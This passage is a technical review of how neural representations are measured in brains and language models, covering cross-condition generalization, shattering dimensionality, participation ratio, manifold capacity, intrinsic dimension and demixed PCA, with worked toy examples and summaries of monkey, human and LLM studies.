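For *ab* the score is −0.83, because the coding directions point almost opposite ways. For random positions in a large population, it is close to zero. A high score usually goes with high CCGP but doesn't guarantee it. For example, if the held-out conditions lie much closer together than the training conditions, a boundary halfway between the training conditions can leave both held-out ones on the same side.

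### The trade-off between flexibility and generalization

A larger *ab* term makes the exclusive-or easier to read but increases the angle between the coding directions for *a*. The table shows both effects in the toy population as the coefficient of *ab* grows from 0.3.

| Coefficient of *ab* | Exclusive-or accuracy | Shattering dimensionality | CCGP for *a* | Parallelism for *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
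| 0.3 | 84% | 0.95 | 99.8% | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 98% | 0.99 | 97% | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 99.96% | over 0.99 | 50% | 0 |

With a coefficient of 1, all four conditions are equally far apart. A decoder can learn any grouping, but training it on two conditions does not help it classify the other two. With a coefficient of 0.6, the population gets most of the benefit of both flexible grouping and generalization to new conditions. Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that a wide range of such distorted squares combine high shattering dimensionality with high CCGP. But the compromise depends on low noise. If the noise in the toy population doubles, a coefficient of 0.6 gives only 84% for the exclusive-or and 82% for CCGP.

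The conflict is greater with more conditions. If three binary variables each have their own perpendicular direction, the eight conditions form a box, and all three variables generalize perfectly. But a flat cut can produce only 7 of the 35 balanced dichotomies. Three separate opposite faces, and four separate a corner and its three neighbours from the rest. The eight conditions must spread over at least six dimensions for flat cuts to produce all 35.

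A downstream neuron can learn an arbitrary new rule by changing only its input weights if the population's shattering dimensionality is high. High CCGP lets it learn a rule from a few conditions and apply it correctly to the rest. Boyle, Posani and colleagues (2024) describe a similar combination in CA2, a region of the mouse hippocampus. Its representations of familiar littermates were high-dimensional, which suits the storage of separate memories, while a shift in the representations' location in activity space let a decoder detect familiarity in general.

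### Reversal learning in monkeys

Bernardi and colleagues measured both properties in two monkeys during a task with a hidden rule. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for every image reversed without warning, and two of the images also changed between rewarded and unrewarded. Each set of rules was a context. After a switch, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong but then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context. They appear to have inferred that all the rules had changed.

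The correct action in this task is an exclusive-or of image and context. For two of the images, the correct action is to release in the first context and hold in the second, and for the other two it is the reverse.

The eight conditions were the combinations of context, action and value (whether the trial ended in a reward). Bernardi and colleagues analysed activity just before an image appeared, when the conditions referred to the previous trial, and just after it appeared.

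| | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Anterior cingulate cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 629 | 414 | 335 |
| Shattering dimensionality before the image | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Shattering dimensionality after the image | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Abstract variables before the image | context, value | context, value, action | context, value, action |
| Is context abstract after the image? | yes | no | weakly |

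The most useful comparison is between decoding accuracy and cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP). After the image appeared, a decoder could read context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the image appeared, decoding accuracy was also about 90%, but CCGP was about 80%, a difference between the two cases that decoding accuracy alone would not have shown.

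Bernardi and colleagues tested whether a plain box could explain the data. They simulated populations with the eight conditions at the corners of a box, and tuned its sides to reproduce the observed CCGP for context, value and action. In each area, the recorded shattering dimensionality was higher than in all 100 simulations. The neurons therefore kept several variables abstract while supporting more groupings than a box allows. The exact values are less certain because they come from pseudo-populations, which lack shared noise.

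CCGP for context was lower on error trials than on correct trials in all three areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by an average of 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 respectively, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. These drops were not significant, but in two of the areas they were about as large as the drops in CCGP. The data are too noisy to rule out that decoding also got worse, so they don't establish that errors affected only the arrangement of the information and left the information itself intact. Bernardi and colleagues also note that an animal could infer the new rules without any abstract representation of context, for instance from a large look-up table of trial sequences.

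A small artificial network with two hidden layers of 100 units had a similar geometry. It was trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 by whether they were odd or even and whether they were above 4. In the second hidden layer, shattering dimensionality was 0.96, so a decoder could read out almost any grouping of the digits. Only the two groupings that the network was trained to report had CCGP significantly above chance. Researchers could therefore use CCGP, but not shattering dimensionality, to identify which variables the network had learned.

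### The same task for people and language models

In 2024, Courellis and colleagues published an experiment in which people did a similar reversal task. *The shape of our thoughts*, the team's own account, describes recordings of more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas of 17 patients who had electrodes implanted to monitor their epilepsy. The patients learned to respond left or right to each image, for rewards that depended on a hidden context. In patients who inferred the rule changes, the hippocampus represented both the context and the images in an abstract format. The researchers did not see this in the other five areas, whereas Bernardi and colleagues had found abstract variables in monkeys' prefrontal cortex as well as the hippocampus. The monkeys had trained extensively, while the patients learned the task during the study. Some patients received the rules verbally, and this produced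 the same geometry as learning by trial and error.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) turned the task into text. Made-up words such as "baf" and "teq" replaced the images, and each line of the prompt contained a word, a response (left or right) and a payoff in dollars. The responses reversed every 15 to 32 trials without notice. On each trial, the researchers gave the model all the earlier lines plus a new word, and its choice was whichever of "left" and "right" it assigned the higher probability.

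People and the open-weight models, whose parameters are public, received different feedback, which matters when comparing them. The 41 people whose sessions Zeng and Wang analysed saw a payoff of $0 after a mistake. For the models, the next line of the prompt showed the correct response and its payoff whatever they had chosen, so they were in effect watching another player who never made a mistake.

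Zeng and Wang tested 11 open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in 30 sessions each. They excluded sessions in which a model had not learned the basic rules. They classified a session as showing inference if the model did significantly better than chance on the second new word after a rule change, which was the first word it could get right by inference. In those sessions, accuracy on that word was about 80% for models and over 90% for people. Models showed inference less often than people did, and larger models showed it more often than smaller ones (the rate had a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of model size).

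The classification is coarse because each session had only 10 to 16 blocks. With 12 rule changes, a model has to be right at least 10 times to pass the test. A model that infers correctly three times out of four would pass in only about 39% of its sessions, so some sessions in the "no inference" group probably contain a good deal of inference.

### What changed inside the models

To measure the geometry, Zeng and Wang used the activity at the end of the prompt, both before and after they added the new word. They combined all layers except the first and last. The eight conditions were the combinations of context, correct response and payoff, as in the monkey experiment. All figures below are for context.

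| | No inference | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Before the word: decoding accuracy | 0.895 | 0.921 |
| Before the word: CCGP | 0.884 | 0.911 |
| Before the word: parallelism | 0.598 | 0.702 |
| After the word: decoding accuracy | 0.728 | 0.861 |
| After the word: CCGP | 0.576 | 0.666 |
| After the word: parallelism | 0.468 | 0.549 |

After the word, sessions with and without inference differed most clearly in the top third of the layers. There, CCGP was 0.155 higher and parallelism 0.064 higher in sessions with inference. Stimulus identity was easy to decode at every depth whether or not the model showed inference.

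The CCGP values after the word are hard to interpret because 0.5, which they barely exceed, isn't the right baseline. The decoder trained on three of the four conditions in each context, so when it was tested on "baf" in the first context, it had usually been trained on "baf" in the second, with the opposite label. If the activity reflected only the word, the decoder would be wrong in 12 of the 16 ways of holding out conditions and at chance in the other four, for a CCGP of 0.125. This probably explains why CCGP in the lower layers was only 0.29 before any training. Zeng and Wang also ran a version that avoids the problem, in which the decoder learned context from two words and was tested on the other two. In that version, CCGP was 0.754 without inference and 0.850 with it. Bernardi and colleagues held out conditions the first way, so strong coding of the image may also have lowered their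 CCGP for context once the image appeared.

Model size is a more serious problem for the comparison. Larger models showed inference more often, so they contributed a disproportionate share of the sessions with inference, and context was also easier to decode in them. Zeng and Wang tested the differences by shuffling the labels "inference" and "no inference" across all sessions rather than within each model, so some of the difference in the table may reflect model size. Comparing error and correct trials within the sessions that showed inference is less open to this objection. Context geometry was weaker on error trials, especially in parallelism, much as CCGP fell on the monkeys' errors.

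The models also differed from the hippocampus. In the recordings from patients, abstract coding of context before the image accompanied successful inference. In the models, context CCGP before the word was already 0.88 in sessions without inference, and it fell once the word appeared. Zeng and Wang suggest that this is because all the earlier trials are still in the prompt. A model can work out the context again from the text each time, whereas a person has to remember it. The models could therefore represent context abstractly without using it, and the successful sessions differed mainly in how parallel the coding directions for context were.

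In sessions with inference, the response was easier to decode, but its coding directions were less parallel. This may be because the correct response is the exclusive-or of context and stimulus. As in the toy population, when each of two variables has nearly parallel coding directions, their exclusive-or has nearly opposite ones, so a geometry that makes both context and stimulus abstract can't easily make the response abstract too.

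### Changing the geometry by training

Zeng and Wang also trained the models in two ways to find out whether behaviour and geometry change together. In the first, they fine-tuned models with ordinary next-token prediction on the text of other sessions of the task, which used different made-up words. They scored only the responses and payoffs, and left out the first trial after each rule change. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%. CCGP for the context variable rose from 0.591 to 0.666 and its parallelism from 0.481 to 0.638, mostly in the middle and upper layers. This shows that the geometry appears when a model learns the task, but learning could change many other things too.

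In the second, they trained only on the geometry and did not ask the model to predict any text. The training objective rewarded parallel coding directions for context, response and payoff. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%, and accuracy on the second new word after a rule change rose from 0.45 to 0.63. The effect depended on which layers they trained:

| Layers trained | Gain in accuracy |
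|---|---|
| Lower | 0.048 |
| Middle | 0.166 |
| Upper | 0.206 |
| All | 0.178 |

The gain from the lower layers was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

This is the better evidence that geometry contributes to inference, since the objective doesn't include the model's output. But the training signal still depended on which response was right, because the researchers sorted trials by true context, correct response and payoff to compute the coding directions. The model may have improved because it learned to represent the correct response, with the parallel directions as a by-product. The small gain from the lower layers is some evidence against this explanation, because those layers received the same labels. Making the directions parallel for groupings irrelevant to the task would test it more directly.

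The objective also pushed the response directions to be parallel, whereas in the successful untrained sessions they had become less parallel. If both geometries support inference, the useful property may be a consistent code for context, regardless of how the other variables are encoded.

### Eight points in thousands of dimensions

Shattering dimensionality transfers less easily to language models than CCGP does. Suppose that each of eight conditions produces exactly the same activity whenever it is repeated. A linear decoder for seven units has seven weights and a threshold, which gives it eight adjustable numbers to fit eight labels. It can therefore fit every possible labelling unless the points have a special arrangement, such as all lying on one plane. A language model has thousands of units per layer, so its shattering dimensionality would be 1 for almost any eight prompts, even if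 the model's weights were random.

Shattering dimensionality is informative in neural recordings because noise blurs the conditions into one another. In an artificial network, something other than noise has to vary within each condition. Bernardi and colleagues used thousands of different handwritten digits. In Zeng and Wang's task, every trial follows a different history, so the activity differs between trials of the same condition. This variation is part of the input, and its amount depends on how the researcher writes the prompts. Longer or more varied histories could lower the score, and near-identical ones could raise it to its maximum. A score of 0.9 in a language model is therefore hard to compare with 0.9 in the hippocampus.

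Reports of shattering dimensionality in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, seem scarce. In their methods, Zeng and Wang use "SD" for decoding accuracy on individual dichotomies. They tested all 35 but don't report the mean, and they base their conclusions on CCGP and parallelism. CCGP is less vulnerable to the ceiling because spare dimensions let a decoder fit its training conditions perfectly but don't help it with the held-out ones. The parallelism score depends only on the average activity in each condition. It has no automatic ceiling in high dimensions either, since random coding directions there are nearly perpendicular.

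### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity is better suited to data with many examples in each class. A manifold here is the cloud of activity vectors produced by all the examples of one class, such as all sentences that express joy. Capacity is roughly the number of classes that a linear decoder can separate per dimension of activity space. The classes can be divided into two groups in many ways, and as the clouds are projected into fewer dimensions, a flat cut can separate the two groups in fewer of those divisions. Capacity is the number of classes divided by the number of dimensions at which the cut works for only half of them.

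If each class is a single point in a random position, the capacity is 2 when there are many classes. With eight points in four dimensions, for example, cuts through the origin can produce exactly half of the 256 possible labellings. Clouds that are wide or spread in many directions take more dimensions to separate, so their capacity is lower. Capacity doesn't hit the ceiling that affects shattering dimensionality, because it measures how few dimensions would be enough, rather than whether the available ones are.

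*The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare two ways of getting a language model to classify text. An instruction described the task and listed the categories, while demonstrations gave example sentences labeled with their categories. Another language model wrote the test sentences, each of which had one of five sentiments, one of five topics and one of five intents.

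Instructions gave better accuracy than five or fewer demonstrations, but even a couple of demonstrations gave higher capacity at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations separated the categories well, but that the model's output layer did not read the activity along the right directions. In support of this, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 across different sets of five demonstrations, while capacity in the final layer hardly changed.

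They also swapped the category names consistently, for example labelling joyful sentences "Anger". The models couldn't learn the new names, yet capacity was about as high as with the correct ones. With arbitrary letters as labels, capacity at the last token was much lower, which suggests that the separation itself was worse. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the two failures had different causes.

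Measuring capacity doesn't replace measuring CCGP, because a model can separate five sentiments in sentences about one topic along directions that don't separate them for another topic. The sentences in this dataset have labels for both sentiment and topic, so a researcher could train a sentiment decoder on some topics and test it on the rest.

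## What does the participation ratio count, and what does it miss?

The participation ratio is an effective number of dimensions that depends only on how the variance of the activity is distributed over directions. It needs no labels, whereas measuring shattering dimensionality requires a researcher to choose conditions and label them.

### From eigenvalues to a number of dimensions

The calculation starts from the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of units varies together. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activity along one of them. For N units, the participation ratio is

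PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²)

The formula is easier to understand in terms of shares. If p₁ is the share of the total variance along the first component, p₂ the share along the second, and so on, then

PR = 1 / (p₁² + … + p_N²)

The sum in the denominator is the chance of picking the same component twice in two independent draws, with probabilities equal to the components' shares. If the activity varies along a single line, that chance is 1 and the ratio is 1. If it varies equally in N directions, the chance is 1/N and the ratio is N. This is the maximum for N components, because unequal shares make a repeat more likely.

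The toy population's average activities have eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 0.09, so the participation ratio is 2.09² / 2.0081, or about 2.18. The third direction adds only 0.18 to the ratio, but no linear decoder could read the exclusive-or without it.

Adding the noise increases each eigenvalue by 0.09 and raises the participation ratio to 2.31. Halving the noise then lowers the ratio to 2.21, but raises the accuracy for the exclusive-or from 84% to 98%.

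The participation ratio can be far smaller than the number of directions in which activity varies. With one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1, the ratio is 200² / 10,100, or about 4, even though the activity varies in 101 directions. If the noise is low enough, each of the hundred weak directions could carry its own variable, and a decoder reading one of them would be unaffected by the strong direction. The decoder's accuracy depends on the size of the signal relative to the noise along the direction it reads. The participation ratio doesn't measure this, because it is computed only from the variance along each direction, whether or not that variance is useful.

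### Recordings from brains

The formula comes from physics, where its reciprocal describes how localised a wave is, and neuroscientists use it to measure the dimensionality of population activity. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) developed a theory of how task complexity governs this dimensionality and tested it on recordings from monkeys making reaching movements. The same year, Litwin-Kumar and colleagues used the ratio in a study of how many synaptic connections a neuron should have.

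A low participation ratio may therefore reflect the experiment more than the brain. The averages for four conditions can span at most three dimensions, and those for eight at most seven, however many neurons the electrodes record.

The number of neurons and stimuli also affects the estimate. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate rule for P stimuli and Q units:

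1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

The rule assumes that P, Q and the true ratio are all large, and that responses have about the same overall size for every stimulus and every unit. If the true ratio is 100, an experiment with 100 neurons and 200 stimuli gives about 40. Differences between brain areas shrink too, so true ratios of 50 and 200 would come out at about 20 and 29 in recordings of 50 neurons and 100 stimuli.

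Chun and colleagues show that small samples bias both the numerator and the denominator. The effect is easiest to see in the denominator, which is the sum of the squared covariances over all pairs of units, including each unit paired with itself. With few stimuli, unrelated units show small covariances by chance, and squaring them makes them add to the sum whether they are positive or negative. With few units, self-pairs make up too large a share of the sum. Both effects make the denominator too large, which lowers the estimate. Noise that is independent across units raises the estimate, as in the toy population.

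Researchers have several ways to deal with this:

- In *Transformation of valence signaling in a striatopallidal circuit*, they drew the same number of neurons at random from each animal 1,000 times and averaged the results. This makes animals comparable, but the values stay too low and the differences too small.
- In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, they used the known effect of the number of neurons to extrapolate to larger populations. The extrapolated values showed no systematic dependence on how many neurons they had recorded. Counting the components needed to explain 70% of the variance has the same bias, but there is no formula for removing it.
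- Chun and colleagues leave out every product in which a stimulus or a unit is paired with itself. This makes the numerator and denominator unbiased, though a small bias remains in their ratio. To remove noise, they record each stimulus twice and multiply activity from one repeat by activity from the other, so that independent noise averages to zero.

Chun and colleagues tested their estimator on calcium imaging, electrode recordings, fMRI and a large language model, and found that its estimates didn't change with sample size. One version corrects only for the limited number of stimuli. It suits artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit but can't run every possible text.

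### What the ratio has shown in artificial networks

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured the participation ratio of the residual stream in small language models with 12 layers and 768 units per layer. In the models that trained successfully, the ratio dropped to about 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the last layer.

Oskin also trained models in ways that changed the ratio. Some had a penalty that pushed every layer's activity towards the directions from which the model reads its next-token prediction. Others had a fixed rotation halfway through the network and a penalty that kept activity away from those directions before the rotation and moved it towards them afterwards. The table shows the average ratio over the first seven layers, accuracy on LAMBADA (a test of predicting the last word of a passage) and perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

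| Training | Participation ratio | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 0.266 | 19.2 |
| Every layer pushed towards the output | 14 | 0.258 | 19.5 |
| Rotation mixing all coordinates | 54 | 0.257 | 19.3 |
| Rotation within pairs of coordinates | 30 | 0.260 | 19.2 |

The ratio varied almost fourfold with hardly any change in quality, and Oskin concludes that it doesn't measure capability in these models. But the table leaves out failed runs, and Oskin used the ratio itself, along with perplexity, to decide which runs had failed. Four of the nine ordinary models failed. In one of those four, the early layers had ratios between 1 and 5, and in another the middle layers exceeded 130. The result therefore holds only within a moderate range, and extreme values may still indicate that training has gone wrong.

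Wider models don't seem to use more dimensions on the same prompts. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and residual streams of 2,880 to 8,192 units. Guda took the activity at the end of each prompt, removed the direction of the predicted token, and split what was left into three groups: the few directions with the most variance, the next few, and the remainder. In the ten instruction-tuned models, the participation ratios of the first two groups averaged about 4 and 10.5 and didn't correlate significantly with width. The participation ratio of the remainder ranged from 33 to 65 and didn't grow with width either.

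The choice of prompts mattered much more. These figures came from 224 variants of 14 questions with fixed answers. On 96 story openings, the average for the first group rose from about 4 to 13.6. Guda also used the ratio to decide how many directions to put in the first two groups, which helps to keep their values small. By the rule for finite samples, a true value of 90 would appear as about 64 with 224 prompts. Wider models may well use more dimensions on a broader range of text.

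Image classifiers with a higher participation ratio tend to perform better. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared 52 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After controlling for the number of parameters, Yadav found that the correlation between accuracy and the ratio in the final representation was 0.67 on ImageNet and 0.75 on another set of images, CIFAR-10. This may reflect how evenly a network separates the classes. If the average representations of ten classes were equally far apart and representations didn't vary within a class, the ratio would be 9. Eleven networks that Yadav trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 had ratios of only 1.9 to 4.2, and the more accurate networks generally had higher ratios.

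Yadav argues that the relationship is causal, because adding noise to the representations reduced accuracy. That is weak evidence, since noise destroys information directly, and equal noise in all directions raises the participation ratio. When Yadav instead kept only the components that made up 95% of the variance, accuracy fell by just 0.03 percentage points on average. The discarded directions therefore contributed little to those classifications, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more dimensions cause better performance. The ratio also can't exceed the number of units in the final representation, which differs between these architectures, and controlling for the number of parameters doesn't fully account for that difference.

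The ratio may be most useful as a check on other measurements. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) studied eight models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. It scored how well each feed-forward unit's weights identified the inputs that drive it, which is one way to measure a model's legibility.

| | Five successful models | Three poor models |
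|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 19.0–19.7 | 21.6–39.5 |
| Participation ratio, early layers | 98–107 | 30–46 |
| Legibility score | 33.6–38.4 | 40.7–49.2 |

The poor models looked more legible, perhaps because they represented less. The worst of the eight had the highest legibility score, so a researcher who selected models by legibility alone would have chosen it. Eight models can't establish a general rule, but they are a good reason to report the two numbers together, as Oskin does.

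### Different quantities under one name

Ordinary models in Oskin's two papers had the same architecture and nearly the same training, yet their average participation ratio in early layers was about 24 in one paper and about 100 in the other. The calculations probably used different samples of activity. The averages also cover slightly different layers, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

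Other papers put different quantities into the formula. Applied to the average activities of the toy population, their versions give different answers:

| Quantity in the formula | Result |
|---|---|
| Covariance eigenvalues | 2.18 |
| Singular values (here, the square roots of those eigenvalues) | 2.53 |
| Mean squared activity of each unit | 2.88 |
| Absolute activities in one condition | 1.38 to 2.53 |

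In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) compute the participation ratio from what they call each unit's energy, its squared activity summed over all tokens. This version measures how evenly the units share the activity but ignores correlations between them. If a hundred units all carry the same variable equally strongly, the energy version gives 100 and the covariance version gives 1. In a standard model with 2 billion parameters, the energy version for the MLP units fell below 5% of the layer's width by about layer 10. A model with narrower middle layers kept about 1,000 effective units there. The second model therefore spread its activity over more units, but it may not have represented more variables.

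*A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to the absolute values within a single vector, which tells an image generator what to draw. In a model called REPA, this vector has 1,152 coordinates and a participation ratio of about 18. This ratio doesn't measure how the vectors for different classes vary. In REPA, those vectors are nearly parallel, with an average cosine of 0.99.

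Pham and colleagues tested whether large coordinates matter more by setting some to zero while the model generated images. They measured the damage with FID, a distance between generated and real images, which was 7.17 for the intact model. Zeroing the 448 smallest coordinates raised FID to 7.21, while zeroing the 8 largest raised it to 524. But zeroing only the 2 largest raised it to just 7.85, so a coordinate's size did not fully predict its importance.

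Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, compute the participation ratio from the singular values of a matrix that predicts future observations from current ones and planned movements. In their simplest task, the ratio falls as the task requires predicting further ahead. The ratio here is a property of the prediction problem and does not depend on whether a network has been trained on it.

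Participation ratios from different papers may not be comparable even when all are calculated from covariance eigenvalues. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the ratio over the successive tokens of one text, which describes how activity changes as a model processes the text. Guda calculated it over the last tokens of many prompts, which describes how the model's final states differ between prompts.

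### A few very large coordinates

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values at a few tokens, often including the first. Researchers call these values massive activations. They are linked to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), one or two early blocks add these values, and one or a few late blocks cancel them.

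Because massive activations are so large and occur at only some tokens, they can account for nearly all the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the share of variance along the first principal component in the middle layers of ten models. If that share is s, the participation ratio is at most 1/s², however the remaining variance is distributed.

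| Model | Share of the first component | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 2.04 |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 1.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 1.002 |

Even in models whose participation ratio is barely above 1, the activity outside the dominant direction takes well over 64 dimensions to describe. Delisle and Tan removed the first component from their measure of error and found that SAEs with 64 active latents still left 12% to 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. An approximation with 64 principal components left even more unexplained.

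Massive activations can also distort comparisons between layers. The ratio will drop where an early block adds them and recover where a late block cancels them, which could look as if the network compresses its representations and then expands them. Massive activations can't fully explain the dip in Oskin's models, because a ratio of 10 means no direction has more than 32% of the variance.

Leaving out the first token sometimes fixes the problem. It cut the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. Removing the first component works in both models, but the result describes only the remaining activity. Researchers should report which method they used, since the choice can change the ratio from about 1 to a much larger number.

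### Features in superposition

The participation ratio can't exceed the number of units, so it can't count features in superposition, where there are more features than units. In the smallest example, one unit's activation is the difference between two sparse features, and the participation ratio is 1.

With more units, the ratio becomes almost insensitive to the number of features. Suppose that d features have random directions in a space of n units, that they vary independently, and that they all have the same variance. The ratio is then approximately

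PR ≈ 1 / (1/n + 1/d)

With 100 units, 1,000 features give a participation ratio of 91, 10,000 features give 99, and 100 perpendicular features give 100. The covariance matrix lacks the information to distinguish these cases because it describes only pairs of units, and many different sets of features can produce the same covariances. Sparse dictionary learning relies on sparsity to tell these sets apart. Real features also differ in variance, and simple ones often dominate, which lowers the ratio without reducing the number of features.

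### Intrinsic dimension

The participation ratio also doesn't distinguish a curved line from a plane. If activity moves around a circle, one number specifies its position, but the variance is equal in two directions, so the ratio is 2. If the loop bends through more directions, the ratio can be much higher. The intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the curve or surface, is 1 for any such loop.

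The usual estimators use the distances between neighbouring points. Along a line, a point's fourth-nearest neighbour is typically about twice as far away as its second-nearest. In ten dimensions it is only about 7% further, because the volume around a point grows much faster with distance. An estimator can therefore calculate the dimension from these ratios, assuming the points are about equally dense within each small neighbourhood.

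*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to four models, each with 4,096 units per layer. It used 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens and treated the activity vectors for each text as a separate cloud of points. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the early to middle layers. It was higher for texts that the models predicted less well, and shuffling the tokens raised the peak.

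Oskin's participation ratio was instead lowest in the middle of the network. The models and samples were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show why "dimensionality rises in the middle layers" means little without the name of the measure. The choice of points also matters. Viswanathan and colleagues cite earlier work that used only the last token of each text and found that shuffling lowered the intrinsic dimension.

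One finding does hold for both measures. Guda cites a study of OPT models in which the intrinsic dimension stayed near 10 as the width grew from 1,024 to 4,096 units, and the participation ratios in Guda's own models didn't grow with width either.

Intrinsic dimension is harder to use on brain recordings. Noise spreads points in every direction, and it can be larger than the signal over the short distances between neighbours. Chun and colleagues note that estimators of intrinsic dimension are often highly sensitive to noise for this reason, whereas two repeats of each stimulus are enough to correct the participation ratio for noise. The problem doesn't arise in artificial networks, which have no such noise.

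## Can demixed PCA separate variables in artificial networks as it does in cortex?

The participation ratio uses the variance along each principal component but ignores the component's direction, which seldom corresponds to a single variable. Demixed principal component analysis (dPCA) modifies PCA to look for directions that each correspond to one variable. It separates variables well in recordings from cortex and has been useful on small recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks. Hardly anyone seems to have tried it on the hidden layers of language models, mainly because free text doesn't meet its requirements.

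### Why ordinary PCA mixes variables

PCA finds the direction along which activity varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on, without using the condition labels. In the toy population, activity varies equally along u and v, so PCA can return any perpendicular pair of directions in their plane, such as one that encodes *a* + *b* and another that encodes *a* − *b*.

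That tie is a special case, but PCA does no better without it. Suppose there is no *ab* term and the direction for *b* is at 60 degrees to u instead of 90. The principal components are then exactly halfway between the two coding directions, so projecting the activity onto them gives multiples of *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. With more data, PCA would only estimate these two mixtures more precisely.

Reading along u doesn't work in this tilted population either, because it gives *a* + *b*/2. To read *a* alone, one has to project onto u − v/√3, which is perpendicular to the direction for *b*. But to rebuild the activity that *a* causes, one multiplies *a* by u. So each variable needs a decoder to read it from the population and a separate encoder to turn the reading back into activity, whereas PCA uses the same direction for both.

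### Splitting the activity into parts

In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) first split the activity into averages, a step they call marginalization. In the toy population, unit 1's mean activity is 0.67 over the two conditions with *a* = +1 and −0.67 over the two with *a* = −1. These two means are the *a* part. The *b* part, found the same way, is −0.67 and 0.67. Subtracting both parts from the unit's activity leaves the interaction, which is 0.10 when the variables agree and −0.10 when they differ.

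Across all three units, the parts are *a*·u, *b*·v and 0.3*ab*·w, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.09. The variables *a* and *b* each account for about 48% of the variance, and their interaction for about 4%. The shares add up to 100% only because the parts are uncorrelated, which requires weighting every condition equally. If some conditions have more trials than others, Kobak and colleagues average within each condition first.

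In a real experiment, time is another variable. Kobak and colleagues group each variable with its interaction with time, because they expect every neural signal to change during a trial. Neural activity in a task with a stimulus and a decision then has four parts, plus trial-to-trial noise: a condition-independent part, which changes over time in the same way in every condition, and parts for the stimulus, the decision and the interaction between them.

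### Fitting the decoders and encoders

For each part, dPCA minimises

L = ‖X_φ − F D X‖² + μ‖F D‖²

X contains the full activity, with one row per unit and one column per data point. X_φ has the same shape but contains only one part of that activity, such as *a*·u. The decoder matrix D reduces X to a few components, and the encoder matrix F rebuilds X_φ from them. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries, and μ is a ridge penalty.

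Because the parts are uncorrelated, the first term splits into two:

‖X_φ − F D X_φ‖² + ‖F D (X − X_φ)‖²

The left-hand term measures how much of the wanted part the components miss, and the right-hand term measures how much of everything else, including noise, leaks into them. PCA has no leakage term because its target is X itself.

Demixed PCA finds its solution without an iterative search. It regresses X_φ on X, runs PCA on the fitted values and keeps the leading directions as the encoder. Multiplying the encoder by the regression matrix gives the decoder. In the toy population, both point along u for the variable *a*. In the tilted version, the encoder is still u, and the decoder is close to u − v/√3. That exact direction would cancel *b* completely but let in more noise, so the best decoder leaves *b* in the reading at about 5% of the strength of *a*.

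Kobak and colleagues chose the penalty by holding out one trial per neuron in each condition and comparing reconstruction errors. On their data, the penalty made almost no difference. They suggest this is because the fit already included each neuron's noise variance, which has a similar effect.

They tested each component by using its decoder as a classifier. They fitted dPCA without the held-out trials, then assigned each held-out trial to the stimulus or decision whose average decoder output was closest to the trial's. They repeated this 100 times with different held-out trials, then ran the whole procedure on 100 shuffled versions of the data, with trials randomly reassigned between conditions. A component counted as significant wherever its accuracy beat all 100 shuffles for at least ten consecutive 10-millisecond time bins.

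### What the components showed in cortex

Kobak and colleagues reanalysed two data sets from monkeys and two from rats. In one experiment, monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and reported which had the higher frequency. The first vibration had one of six frequencies and the monkey made one of two decisions, which gave 12 conditions. The data included recordings from 832 prefrontal neurons.

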